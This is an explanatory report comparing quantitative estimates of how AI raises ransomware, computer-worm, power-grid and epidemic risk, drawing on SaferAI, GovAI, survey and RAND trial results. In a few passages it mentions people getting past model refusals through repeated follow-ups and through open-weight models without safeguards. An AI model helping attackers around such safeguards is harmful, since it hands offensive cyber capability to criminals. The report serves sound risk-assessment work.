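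No factor is consistently the main driver across the nine scenarios, and one that accounts for most of the rise in one scenario may matter little, or even fall, in another. The only consistent pattern is that the number of attempts per attacker never contributes most. The simulated experts reasoned that more attacks would raise the risk of police detection and require infrastructure that the criminals lack.

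Human experts raised similar objections when they discussed ransomware attacks on small companies. Some argued that the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation is gaining the trust of the people who run it. LockBit, for example, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work independently with old, freely available code, though victims may be less likely to pay a group with no reputation. The experts also disagreed about whether AI would raise ransoms. Criminals already base their demands on what a company can afford, but an AI that sorted through stolen files might find more damaging material to threaten victims with.

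*Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the work, also compares the steps at which attackers fail. In small-company ransomware attacks without AI, it reports, criminals who have entered a network fail more often at gaining wider permissions than at moving between its computers. With late-2025 AI, they fail more often at moving between computers, because AI helps much more with gaining permissions. At saturation, getting into the network becomes a less important obstacle than either. Defenders who strengthened the weakest step of 2024 might therefore be protecting the wrong step two years later.

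SaferAI calculated that the four factors contribute about equally to the uncertainty in total yearly losses. Even a trial that measured AI's effect on success rates exactly would therefore not remove most of that uncertainty.

SaferAI calls its results illustrative and advises against using them directly for decisions until someone has validated them. It considers them useful for comparisons, such as judging which defences to strengthen first.

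### An estimate for the AI of 2025

SaferAI's "late-2025 AI" was somewhat weaker than the best models of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 20 of the 37 Cybench tasks that Anthropic tried. SaferAI assumed that it would have failed the five that Anthropic didn't try, and matched the result to a task that the fastest human team solved in 45 minutes. But experts had answered questions about only a few tasks, so SaferAI used the hardest of those below that level. The simulated experts had been asked about a 43-minute task, but the closest one for the human experts took 11 minutes, so the human experts' estimate for the AI of 2025 describes a considerably weaker system.

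SaferAI needed a different conversion for BountyBench because the benchmark's tasks have no official order of difficulty. It ranked 47 tasks from easiest to hardest and found that the best AI system with published results had solved numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, and adding the 15th would exceed 113, so SaferAI treated the AI as able to solve only the first 14, even though it had solved the 41st. SaferAI also had no BountyBench results for newer models, and it thinks it probably underestimated the uplift as a result.

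AI models have also become better at cyber tasks. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in the Cybench benchmark in May 2024, the leading models of early 2025 solved about 20%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 55% that autumn. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a separate set of cyber tasks to estimate the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long human experts need for it. In late 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since reached the limit of AISI's test set and risen well above the earlier trend. AISI limits how much text a model may process per task, so its figures understate what the models can do.

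A model that solves all of AISI's tasks can probably solve most of Cybench too, although the two sets of tasks differ and AISI's cover only some of the skills a real attack requires. If so, SaferAI's estimates for saturated benchmarks describe current AI better than its estimates for 2025 AI, and the table's multiplier for small-company ransomware rises from about 2.5 to 5.7.

Those estimates are also the highest the models can give, because once an AI solves every task, a much more capable successor gets the same score and therefore the same estimated harm. Krys wrote in the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* that SaferAI is adding other indicators, including simulated networks for AI systems to attack and records of real incidents.

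All these estimates assume unrestricted access to the AI. Criminals who cannot get round a developer's safeguards can wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on its short tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on its longer simulated attacks. That is a gap of four to seven months between open-weight models and the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. By mid-2026 anyone could download a model roughly as capable as those SaferAI treated as the state of the art in October 2025. If the gap stays this short, safeguards on closed models can delay criminals' access to a given level of ability by only about half a year.

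## Could AI lead to very large cyberattacks, such as worms and blackouts?

SaferAI's nine cyber models each cover an attack on one organisation. GovAI has studied two kinds of attack that could cost tens of billions of dollars in a single event: a computer worm that destroys data around the world, and a blackout across much of the United States. Both reports are dated July 2026 on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page. For worms, GovAI concludes that one scarce skill holds most attackers back, and that an AI system that supplied it could add billions of dollars a year to the expected damage. It also concludes that a blackout on that scale would take many skills and a large organisation, so AI help with any one skill would probably change little.

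### Two worms and a leak

A worm copies itself from computer to computer, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each one. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) models worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many machines. Two such worms, both from 2017, may have been the most expensive cyberattacks ever. North Korea released WannaCry, apparently to raise money, and it caused about $1 billion of damage. Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, but it spread to companies elsewhere and caused about $10 billion.

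Both figures are rough. The NotPetya estimate relies mainly on one academic study, which added up $1.8 billion of losses at eight companies and estimated that firms further down their supply chains lost $7.3 billion in revenue. The estimate may be too high, because rivals probably picked up some of the lost sales, or too low, because the study left out Ukrainian companies and Ukraine had about three quarters of the infections. A cruder calculation, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about the cost to his country, gives $2.6 billion worldwide. For WannaCry, Halstead and Righetti found no rigorous estimate of the total. They scaled up the losses of English hospitals to get about $1 billion, and put the upper limit at $4 billion by assuming that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection.

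Both worms used exploits that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw to break into or control a computer. A group called the Shadow Brokers stole the exploits and published them in April 2017. WannaCry appeared in May and NotPetya in June.

Halstead and Righetti call exploits of this power "elite exploits". An elite exploit requires no action by the victim, lets the attacker run any program from a distance with at least an administrator's powers, and works on more than 10 million machines. They argue that developing one is harder than all the other work of making a destructive worm combined, for three reasons:

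- A dataset of major worms since 1998 lists thirteen between 1999 and 2004, many of them apparently the work of lone hackers. Software companies then improved their email filters and automatic updates. Since 2009 the dataset has only WannaCry and NotPetya, which both followed the leak.
- Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit. If ordinary hackers could make them, there would be many more for sale and the price would collapse. The part of a worm that encrypts or wipes files sells for about $1,000.
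- NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on the main exploit that both worms used.

The same history is also evidence that building a worm is difficult even for people who already have the exploits. After the leak, every hacker had the exploits for free, and Halstead and Righetti think that some lone hackers would have been glad to release a destructive worm. Yet only two states did so in the few months before most users installed Microsoft's fix, and North Korea's code was full of errors. If an AI system helped people write exploits but not build the rest of the worm, many of them could still fail.

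Two attacks are also a small sample. Russia could probably make its own elite exploits, and may have used the leaked ones because they were about to lose their value. If so, the leak made Russia more willing to attack without making it more capable. Expert reviewers also suggested that some worms could do comparable harm without an elite exploit. If they are right, a company that tests only whether its AI can make elite exploits might notice the danger too late.

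### Who could make a worm, and who would

The risk model estimates the chance that at least one attacker releases a major worm in a given year, instead of the number of attempts. Halstead and Righetti sort attackers into five levels by their resources. For each level, they estimate the chance that an attacker is able to make such a worm and the chance that at least one would be willing to release it. The table gives their central estimates for one year, assuming that AI improves no further.

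| Attacker | Number in the world | Can develop an elite exploit | Can do the rest | At least one is willing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | about 1 million | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| Lone professional | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.1% | 8% | 85% |
| Team of ten professionals | 100 to 1,000 | 6% | 33% | 4% |
| State with teams of 100 | 10 to 50 | 33% | 100% | 4% |
| State with teams of 1,000 | about 5 | 95% | 100% | 3% |

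Few attackers are both willing and able to launch a very large cyberattack. Lone hackers have released worms for political reasons or to show off. Criminal groups prefer attacks that attract less attention from the police. Conficker, a worm built by one Ukrainian group, spread so widely that the group never used it for a major attack. States risk retaliation and damage to themselves, as Russia found when NotPetya hit Russian companies. North Korea is the main exception, since it is already under heavy sanctions and has few computers connected to the internet.

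Multiplying across a row gives the yearly chance of an attack from that level, *p*. The chance of at least one attack from any level is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)

The expected damage is this chance multiplied by the damage of one attack. Halstead and Righetti count only the year's first major worm, because that attack could inspire imitators or lead companies to improve their defences, and they had no good way to model either effect.

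With the values in the table, the model gives about a 4% chance of such a worm each year, nearly all of it from states. The two such worms between 2009 and 2025 imply about 13% a year. The model leaves out the possibility of another leak like the one that gave the 2017 attackers their exploits, so it makes sense that its figure is lower.

Halstead and Righetti also put these questions to cybersecurity experts and superforecasters. Entering the median answers into the same formula gives about 26% for the superforecasters and 38% for the experts. Most of the experts' figure comes from their median estimate of a 35% chance that one of the most capable states would be willing to release a destructive worm within a year. Halstead and Righetti's own estimate was 3%. The superforecasters were more worried about criminal teams and second-tier states. Nobody has much evidence on any of these probabilities,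 since NotPetya is the only case of a leading state releasing a worm of this kind.

The three sets of estimates agree more closely about who is able to carry out such attacks, partly because Halstead and Righetti moved their own estimates towards the survey's answers wherever the evidence was unclear.

### The damage from one worm

WannaCry and NotPetya could have been far worse. WannaCry contained an off switch, which a security researcher found and triggered about seven hours into the attack. Russia designed NotPetya to keep the damage within Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti used several methods to estimate what a worst-case version of either worm would have cost in 2017.

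| Method | Estimated damage |
|---|---|
| WannaCry keeps spreading at its early pace for 2 to 13 more hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
| The world loses the same share of its output as Ukraine's finance minister claimed (0.5%) | $408 billion |
| The world replaces the same share of its computers as a Ukrainian official claimed (5%) | $25 billion |
| Three worm scenarios by the insurer Lloyd's | $85 billion to $193 billion |

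Halstead and Righetti don't believe a worm would cause trillions of dollars in damage. It would slow down as it ran out of new computers to infect, and companies would disconnect their machines. Damage also isn't proportional to infections, because a company may have to stop work after losing only a tenth of its computers. In the Lloyd's scenarios, the worm infects only about 1.5% to 4% of the world's computers, at a cost of about $2,600 per infected computer, much less than the $17,000 that Halstead and Righetti estimate for NotPetya.

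They conclude that the worst case was on the order of $100 billion. Security has improved since 2017, and a worm would now have to be more sophisticated to spread as far, so they regard that figure as near the top of what is possible today. They suggest a range of $10 billion to $150 billion for a worm released now.

When they run the survey answers through the model, however, they use a range of $1 billion to $150 billion. If that range is a lognormal 90% interval, its median is about $12 billion, compared with $39 billion if the range started at $10 billion.

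### What the AI would have to do

The estimates of AI's effect all depend on one hypothetical test result, which Halstead and Righetti call "Elite Exploit Uplift". In this scenario, a study at the end of 2025 finds that access to leading AI models enables 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers (the "lone professionals" in the table) to find software flaws and write elite exploits, given three months of full-time work. Also in the scenario, the developer has published the AI as an open-weight model with no safeguards. The estimates compare this with a world in which AI stays as it was at the time of the survey, so they leave out any help that attackers already had from AI in 2025.

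| Measure | Change if the hypothetical comes true |
|---|---|
| Expected damage from the year's first major worm, from the risk model | Up by $1 billion to $10 billion |
| Chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in 2026, asked directly | About three times as high |
| Total expected damage from such worms in 2026, asked directly | Two to five times as high, at tens of billions of dollars |

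Halstead and Righetti summarise the direct answers as a three- to fivefold increase in risk. If "tens of billions" means at least $20 billion, a fivefold increase implies a starting point of at least $4 billion a year. Worms of this kind have cost less than $1 billion a year on average since 2009, so the respondents already expected the near future to be considerably worse than the past.

In the risk model, the harm AI adds depends on whether it helps with the rest of the worm as well as the exploit. If AI raises the lone professionals' chance of developing an exploit to 25% and changes nothing else in the table, their chance of being able to do the whole job is 25% × 8%, or 2%. The yearly chance of a major worm then rises from 4.2% to 5.8%. At $12 billion per worm, AI adds about $200 million a year in expected harm. If AI also makes the rest of the work easy, the yearly chance rises to about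 25%, and AI adds about $2.5 billion. Halstead and Righetti consider the second case plausible, because writing exploits and writing worms both draw on general programming ability.

The model probably understates the risk from lone hackers because it multiplies the 85% chance that at least one lone professional is willing by the 25% chance that a randomly chosen one is able, which gives 21%. But if a quarter of lone professionals are able, that is thousands of people, and the risk depends on whether any of them is willing. An 85% chance of at least one willing attacker corresponds to an average of about 1.9 willing attackers a year. If a quarter of these are able, the average is 0.47, which means a 38% chance of at least one. The added damage would then be about $4.4 billion instead of $2.5 billion. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate term for the number of attackers might have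 been better.

Their published central values are medians, as in Righetti's model of epidemics, so the average added damage is higher. If damage follows a lognormal curve ranging from $1 billion to $150 billion, the mean is about three times the median.

### Who answered the survey

The Forecasting Research Institute helped run the survey in two waves. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered in July and August 2025, and thirteen superforecasters and four experts answered in December 2025 and January 2026. With so few respondents, one or two different answers could noticeably shift a median, especially among the experts.

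The direct questions about total risk were in the first wave. The figures for ability and willingness over a full year come from the second wave, so the expert estimates in the risk model reflect the views of four people. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report.

Respondents read a 16-page summary of the argument that left out the authors' numbers, so their answers are more independent than those of the reviewers in Righetti's biological study, who saw his estimates first. But the survey was not a Delphi study, so respondents did not discuss or revise their answers. The summary also presented the elite exploit as the bottleneck, which may have encouraged respondents to accept that part of the argument.

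### Defenders and release policies

The risk model includes no benefit to defenders from AI, although AI can find flaws for software companies as well as for attackers. Halstead and Righetti expect attackers to gain more than defenders for between two weeks and three months after the release of a more capable AI model. AI can help find flaws and write fixes faster, but users still have to install the fixes. Data from 2008 to 2014 suggest that it took about 100 days for half of users to do so. Halstead and Righetti think that 90% of users of widely used software now install fixes within two weeks to three months.

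After that, the balance between attackers and defenders is unclear. Software companies can use AI to check new products before releasing them, and Halstead and Righetti expect this to start helping defenders after about 6 to 12 months, as newer software replaces older versions. An estimate that gives defenders no benefit for a year probably overstates the risk in the later months.

The survey also asked about two alternatives to releasing the model openly without safeguards. Under one policy, the developer keeps the model on its own servers, trains it to refuse dangerous requests and tries to prevent jailbreaks. Under the other, vetted defenders get an unrestricted version four months before the open release.

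The median expert and the median superforecaster thought both policies would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Several noted that safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers. Stopping them would still be a large benefit in this model, because lone hackers are the group most willing to release a worm. States could probably get around the safeguards, but the most capable ones can already make elite exploits.

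Several respondents doubted four months would be enough for defenders, and some thought the open release afterwards would cancel much of the gain. Halstead and Righetti's figures support part of this doubt, since four months is long enough for most users to install a fix once one exists, but not for companies to replace old software with versions they have checked with AI.

### How close AI is to this level

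The median expert expected AI to reach the hypothetical level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. At the time of the survey, leading AI models were good at finding flaws but poor at turning them into exploits. Halstead and Righetti describe Anthropic's later Claude Mythos as dramatically better at writing exploits, and they now think both forecasts look conservative.

They don't think AI has reached this level, because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards when they wrote the report. They had not studied Mythos's exploit-writing in depth, but they find it hard to rule out that an equally capable open-weight model would reach the level. Researchers would need a trial like Active Site's, with lone hackers instead of biology novices, to settle the question.

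AISI recorded the jump in ability from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. If open-weight models still lag by four to seven months, as they have recently, one would match Mythos between August and November. But AISI measured that lag on models from before the jump, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) warns that the result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump.

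Evidence from Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models, suggests a longer wait, at least for exploits. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model in July and, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, has since published its parameters. AISI and its US counterpart CAISI (2026) tested it on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results.

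| Models | Average score | Flaws that led to full control |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US models, safeguards off | 76.2% | 20 of 41 |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 32.2% | 0 of 41 |
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | 24.4% | 0 of 41 |

Open-weight models were therefore still well behind in July on the skill that matters most for the worm model. The Decoder suggests this may be because Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the answers of an Anthropic model, as US officials have alleged. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain little about exploits. If that explanation is right, open-weight models could take longer to catch up on exploits than on other tasks, but it is only a guess based on an unproven accusation.

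The test is also less demanding than the hypothetical in one way and more demanding in another. A browser flaw usually affects only people who open a malicious page, so an exploit for one would not count as elite by Halstead and Righetti's definition. But the institutes tested what AI models do by themselves, while in the hypothetical a person with some skill has three months to work with the AI.

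### Why a $100 billion blackout is different

Matthew van der Merwe's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, published by GovAI, starts from a given amount of damage and works out what an attack would have to achieve to cause it. It estimates that $100 billion of damage would require a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week.

That is 700 million person-days without power, so the estimate implies a cost of about $140 per person per day. The US economy produces roughly $240 per person per day, so this would mean losing more than half of normal output in the affected area. Van der Merwe calculates that the blackout would be about 10,000 times larger than any that a cyberattack has caused, which implies that the largest on record was equivalent to about 70,000 people losing power for one day.

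He considers two ways attackers could cause such a blackout: physically damaging critical equipment, or setting off a failure that spreads through the grid and then keeping the power off. In both cases, attackers mostly lack the operational capacity, meaning the people, money and organisation, to combine many skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, rather than any single narrow skill. Unlike a worm, which spreads by itself once built, an attack on the grid requires work on many separate targets.

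Help with one task would matter little in an attack that requires many. Suppose that an attack needs 50 separate operations to succeed and that each has a 90% chance. All 50 succeed about 0.5% of the time. If AI makes one of them certain to succeed, the chance rises only to about 0.6%. If AI raises all of them to 95%, the chance rises to about 8%. A real attack could probably survive some failures, but an AI system would still have to be good at nearly everything involved, so a test of a single skill would be a poor measure of the risk.

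An AI system with such broad ability could take the place of the missing organisation. Van der Merwe accepts this, but argues that a system that let less skilled attackers cause a $100 billion blackout would probably pose more serious risks in other areas. A developer would then have reason to add safeguards before the grid scenario became the main concern.

The most capable states may already be able to carry out such attacks. Their willingness to do so outside a war appears to depend mostly on their fear of retaliation or escalation, so it is unclear how much the risk they pose would change if AI made the attacks easier. The worm model similarly gives these states a 95% chance of being able to develop an elite exploit but only a 3% chance of being willing to release a worm.

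For these reasons, GovAI considers the $100 billion scenario a poor trigger for costly safeguards aimed specifically at grid attacks. It suggests that capability thresholds may be more useful if based on attacks causing $10 billion of damage, which appear much easier. If damage is proportional to the number of people affected, a $10 billion attack would still leave about 10 million people without power for a week, a thousand times the record.

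## Do the estimates agree, and can they be tested?

Most of the models compare the risk with and without a particular AI ability. In the main results, the ability makes harm from epidemics, worms or ransomware roughly two to seven times as likely or as costly. The table gives 90% ranges where the modellers published them.

| Assumed AI ability | What the estimate measures | Without it | With it | Ratio | Who estimated it |
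|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaches novices in laboratory work and planning | Yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) | 7 | Righetti |
| The same | The same | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) | 6 | His 11 reviewers |
| Matches a top team of virologists on a test | Chance in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 | 46 experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues |
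| Enables half of non-experts to make influenza | The same | 0.3% | 1.25% | 4.2 | The same experts |
| Helps 25% of novices succeed in a laboratory trial | Nearly the same | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.3 | 77 forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues |
| Enables 25% of lone professional hackers to write elite exploits | Chance in 2026 of a worm causing $10 billion of damage or more | about 12% | 41% | 3.5 | 8 experts surveyed by Halstead and Righetti |
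| The same | The same | about 5% | 15% | 3 | 13 superforecasters in the same survey |
| Equals the best AI of late 2025 | Yearly cost of one kind of ransomware attack | $104 million | $258 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | 2.5 | Simulated experts of Murray and colleagues |
| Solves nearly all tasks in two cyber benchmarks | The same | $104 million | $590 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) | 5.7 | The same simulated experts |

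Each ransomware total is the product of its factors' most likely values, while the ranges come from SaferAI's simulation. The worm figures without the ability follow from the reported probabilities and ratios.

Some results fall well outside this band. Righetti's estimate of yearly deaths rises 26-fold if AI also helps to discover viruses. His six specialists expected the two AI coaches to raise deaths by only 40%. In SaferAI's model, the AI of late 2025 reduced harm in two of nine scenarios.

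The ratios also use different baselines. SaferAI's is a world without AI, Righetti's is the present, and Halstead and Righetti's is a future in which AI stops improving. The 0.3% from Williams and colleagues includes whatever help the experts expected AI to give by 2028, so a ratio measured against a world without AI would be higher than 5.

### Ratios and amounts

The ratio of harm with AI to harm without it is the easiest result to agree on, because factors that AI doesn't change cancel out. Righetti assumes that, with or without the AI coaches, a release has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, which would kill 2.5 million people. If both figures were ten times too high, the estimated deaths would be a hundred times too high, but the ratio would still be seven.

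Limits on harm depend on how much harm AI adds, which depends heavily on the baseline risk. A fivefold rise from 0.3% adds 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of a large epidemic, or at least 1,200 expected deaths. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of forecasters put the starting risk at 0.005% or less, so the same fivefold rise would add at most 0.02 points. Two people who agree on the ratio can therefore differ by a factor of 60 on the number of expected deaths AI adds.

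### How independent are the estimates?

Many of the same people worked on these estimates. Righetti wrote the epidemic model and co-wrote the worm report, the cybercrime baseline and the survey by Williams and colleagues. He is also a senior author of the Active Site trial. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Williams survey and helped with both of GovAI's surveys. It recommended the five superforecasters who reviewed Righetti's model, choosing people who had given high-quality answers to its own survey.

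Righetti also drew on the survey to estimate laboratory success, persistence, intent and the chance that an epidemic takes off. He then compared his most severe scenario with the survey's answers and found them similar. Because some of his inputs came from the survey, this is a weaker check than a comparison with an unrelated source.

Respondents to both GovAI surveys had also read the modellers' arguments before they answered.

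A standard formula shows how much this could matter. If *n* estimates have equally large errors and each pair of errors has correlation *r*, their average is as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, four estimates are worth 1.6 independent ones, and no number of further estimates would be worth more than two. Nobody has measured the correlation in this field, so 0.5 is only an illustration.

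SaferAI's team overlaps least with the other groups, although Omer Nevo, a co-author of its cyber report, also commented on the worm report. But a single language model supplied the AI estimates for eight of SaferAI's nine scenarios.

### Assumptions they have in common

Unrelated teams can make the same mistake if they share an assumption. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), which came out of a workshop with 22 experts, argues that similar results from models with different assumptions are a reason for more confidence. The models in this report share at least four assumptions.

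Righetti's model at most doubles attackers' intent, and the worm model keeps each group's willingness to attack constant. If easier attacks tempted many more people, both models would underestimate the risk, and Righetti warns that the underestimate could be large.

Some estimates assume that defenders do not adapt, although past worms seem to have pushed companies to improve their security. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026), a news release from the US National Academies, similarly forecasts more danger at first, then stronger security in the long run if governments and companies invest and coordinate. Estimates that leave out these improvements are probably too high for later years.

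Attackers face no safeguards. This is right for open-weight models and too pessimistic for closed ones, at least where less skilled attackers are concerned.

The models estimate each scenario separately. A criminal group that takes up ransomware because AI made it easier may give up invoice fraud, so adding the increases from both scenarios would count that group twice. But the models cover only some of the possible attacks. Jackson and colleagues say many current estimates may in effect be lower bounds, which are useful for comparing defences but poorly suited to showing that an AI system is safe.

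These errors run in both directions, and nobody knows their sizes.

### An older dispute about terrorism

Experts argued about this kind of calculation long before AI was part of it. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails by counting past failures. There have been too few terrorist attacks to estimate a frequency this way, and terrorists also study safety systems and look for ways around them.

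Righetti traces the debate through a 2008 report in which the US National Academies reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment and called for change. Brown and Cox (2011) argued that probabilistic methods can mislead terrorism analysts. According to Righetti, Aven and Renn (2009) accepted expert judgement as the main way to reduce uncertainty where data are sparse, but wanted "semi-quantitative" analysis that combines numbers with written discussion. Righetti followed much of this advice by keeping his model simple, explaining his reasoning at length and choosing specialists with opposing views.

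Righetti cites Peppin and colleagues (2024) for the view that discussion of AI-assisted bioterrorism is speculative. On cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues cite Lukosiute and Swanda (2025) for the criticism that benchmarks test abilities in isolation and leave out the attackers and their targets.

The second criticism supports risk models as much as it counts against them, because the models include the attackers and targets that benchmarks omit. Both critics later worked on risk estimates. Swanda co-wrote SaferAI's cyber report, and Lukosiute was lead author of GovAI's cybercrime baseline. Peppin and colleagues' objection is harder to answer, because splitting a speculative risk into six factors doesn't make the factors less speculative.

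The modellers reply that stated numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. Halstead and Righetti add that the alternative, intuition, is also prone to bias. They concede that readers tend to give numbers too much weight, and try to counter this by using wide ranges and stating their confidence, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does.

The worm survey supports part of this reply. Experts and superforecasters broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed about which attackers it would come from. Verbal estimates would probably have hidden this disagreement. This doesn't mean that either group is right.

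### One group, two answers

Halstead and Righetti asked some of their questions in two ways, which gives a rough test of consistency. They first asked for the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 if AI did not improve. If such a worm would cause $10 billion to $100 billion of damage, the median answers imply expected losses for 2026 of $2.4 billion from the experts and $990 million from the superforecasters. The historical average is about $1 billion a year.

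Halstead and Righetti then asked the same respondents how likely various total losses were for the whole year. The answers implied losses about ten times the historical average. Smaller worms can't explain the gap, because most of the expected damage should come from the few largest attacks, so Halstead and Righetti call these baselines implausible. Their report's summary nevertheless includes a rise "to tens of billions of dollars" that comes from this second question.

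Very unlikely disasters probably account for much of the excess. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If such an event cost $3 trillion, that chance alone would add nearly $3 billion to expected annual damage, more than the whole estimate from the first question. Few people can say whether 0.095% is a better estimate than 0.01%, but choosing one over the other changes the total by billions of dollars.

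### How long would it take to find out?

Actuaries check a model of flood damage against records of past floods. No such records exist for epidemics started with AI help, and Righetti cites JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, on how little past events help in forecasting events this rare.

If one forecaster puts the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%, they give a year without an epidemic probabilities of 99.7% and 98.5%. Such a year favours the lower forecast by only about 1%, so it would take roughly 250 of them to shift the odds between the forecasts by a factor of 20. An epidemic would shift the odds towards the higher forecast by a factor of five, but too late for the forecast to serve its purpose.

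Estimates of worm risk are easier to test. If the yearly chance of a large worm is either 12% or 41%, each year without one multiplies the odds in favour of the lower figure by about 1.5, and eight such years would multiply them by more than 20. This assumes the risk stays constant, though, and AI systems will change many times in eight years.

### What the loss data show

A predicted rise in cybercrime should be easier to check, because cybercrime happens every day. The FBI published its 2025 totals in spring 2026, so its 2026 figures will probably not be out until spring 2027. The latest full-year total is $21.0 billion of reported US losses in 2025, up 26% from $16.6 billion in 2024, according to a summary by the news site AllMind.

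Losses rose 26% in 2025, more than the 20% rise that GovAI calculates would add $100 billion to the worldwide cost of cybercrime. But they had been growing faster before 2025. They rose 33% in 2024, according to the Ukrainian news site 112.ua. The blog post *Internet crime losses triple in three years* (2026) puts the 2025 total at five times the 2020 level, an average growth of 38% a year. (Despite its title, the post says that losses doubled in three years.)

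The effect of AI depends on how fast losses would have grown without further help from it, which nobody knows:

| Assumed growth without further AI help | Losses in 2025 without it | Implied effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $18.3 billion | +15% |
| 20% | $19.9 billion | +5% |
| 30% | $21.6 billion | −3% |

Part of the growth may come from better reporting. The number of complaints rose from 859,000 to over a million, so the average loss per complaint rose by at most about 9%.

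In 2025 the FBI also counted complaints involving AI for the first time. It recorded 22,300, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. This is a poor measure of uplift because some of these criminals would have succeeded without AI, and some victims of AI-assisted fraud presumably never learned that AI was involved.

Even with perfect attribution, the FBI's data would be of little use for testing SaferAI's nine models, which cover attacks on organisations. The largest losses in the data involve cryptocurrency (over $11 billion) and investment fraud ($8.6 billion), and many of the victims are individuals.

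Smaller effects would be even harder to detect. In March 2026, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti updated *Global Cybercrime Damages*, the full report behind GovAI's baseline, to cover the uplift needed for $10 billion and $1 billion of extra damage. Those amounts would raise annual damage of $500 billion by 2% and 0.2%, while the growth rate of reported US losses changed by seven percentage points between 2024 and 2025.

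### RAND's hacking trial

Researchers can test parts of a model sooner than they can test its overall estimate. The Active Site trial did this for laboratory skills. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on hacking that the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned from the research organisation RAND.

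Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants, some novices and others with technical skills, attempted cybersecurity challenges. RAND gave half of them access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and gave the other half no AI tools. The challenges covered network operations, operating systems and software flaws, and formed three attack chains.

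Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI, and most of the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences could also be due to chance.

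An 18-point gain would matter a great deal if it were real, but the trial was probably too small to tell. If 30% of novices could complete the chain without AI, a trial would need about 115 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 48%. RAND had fewer than 80 people in each group, including the technical participants.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it gave them basic skills and motivation to continue, more than a steady advantage at every task. Novices in the Active Site trial also seemed to benefit mainly at the start. If this pattern holds outside a trial, AI may affect how many people take up hacking more than how often a given attack succeeds. The number of attackers is among the quantities that SaferAI's experts disagreed about most, which makes it part of the weakest area of the model.

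The trial may understate the help available to a determined attacker. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up attempts, whereas the risk models assume unrestricted access. The trial also used older AI models than those that made the jump in hacking ability in April 2026. Aguirre co-authored SaferAI's cyber report, so the trial is not entirely independent of the risk models either, though a measured result depends less on its authors' opinions than a forecast does.

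### Problems without a solution

Jackson and colleagues suggest using trials like RAND's to validate part of a model, by comparing the measured uplift with the model's estimate before adding the new data to the model. Risk modellers could also ask their panels to predict each trial's result, as Parry and colleagues did for Active Site's trial.

Murray, Krys and others who wrote the paper also built SaferAI's models, so its list of unsolved problems is partly self-criticism. The most basic problem is that a model can't be shown to be accurate until the disaster it is meant to prevent has happened. Until then, modellers can at least check how much a result changes when they vary each input, and whether the ranking of the inputs stays the same when different experts supply the numbers, though a model can pass both checks and still be wrong.

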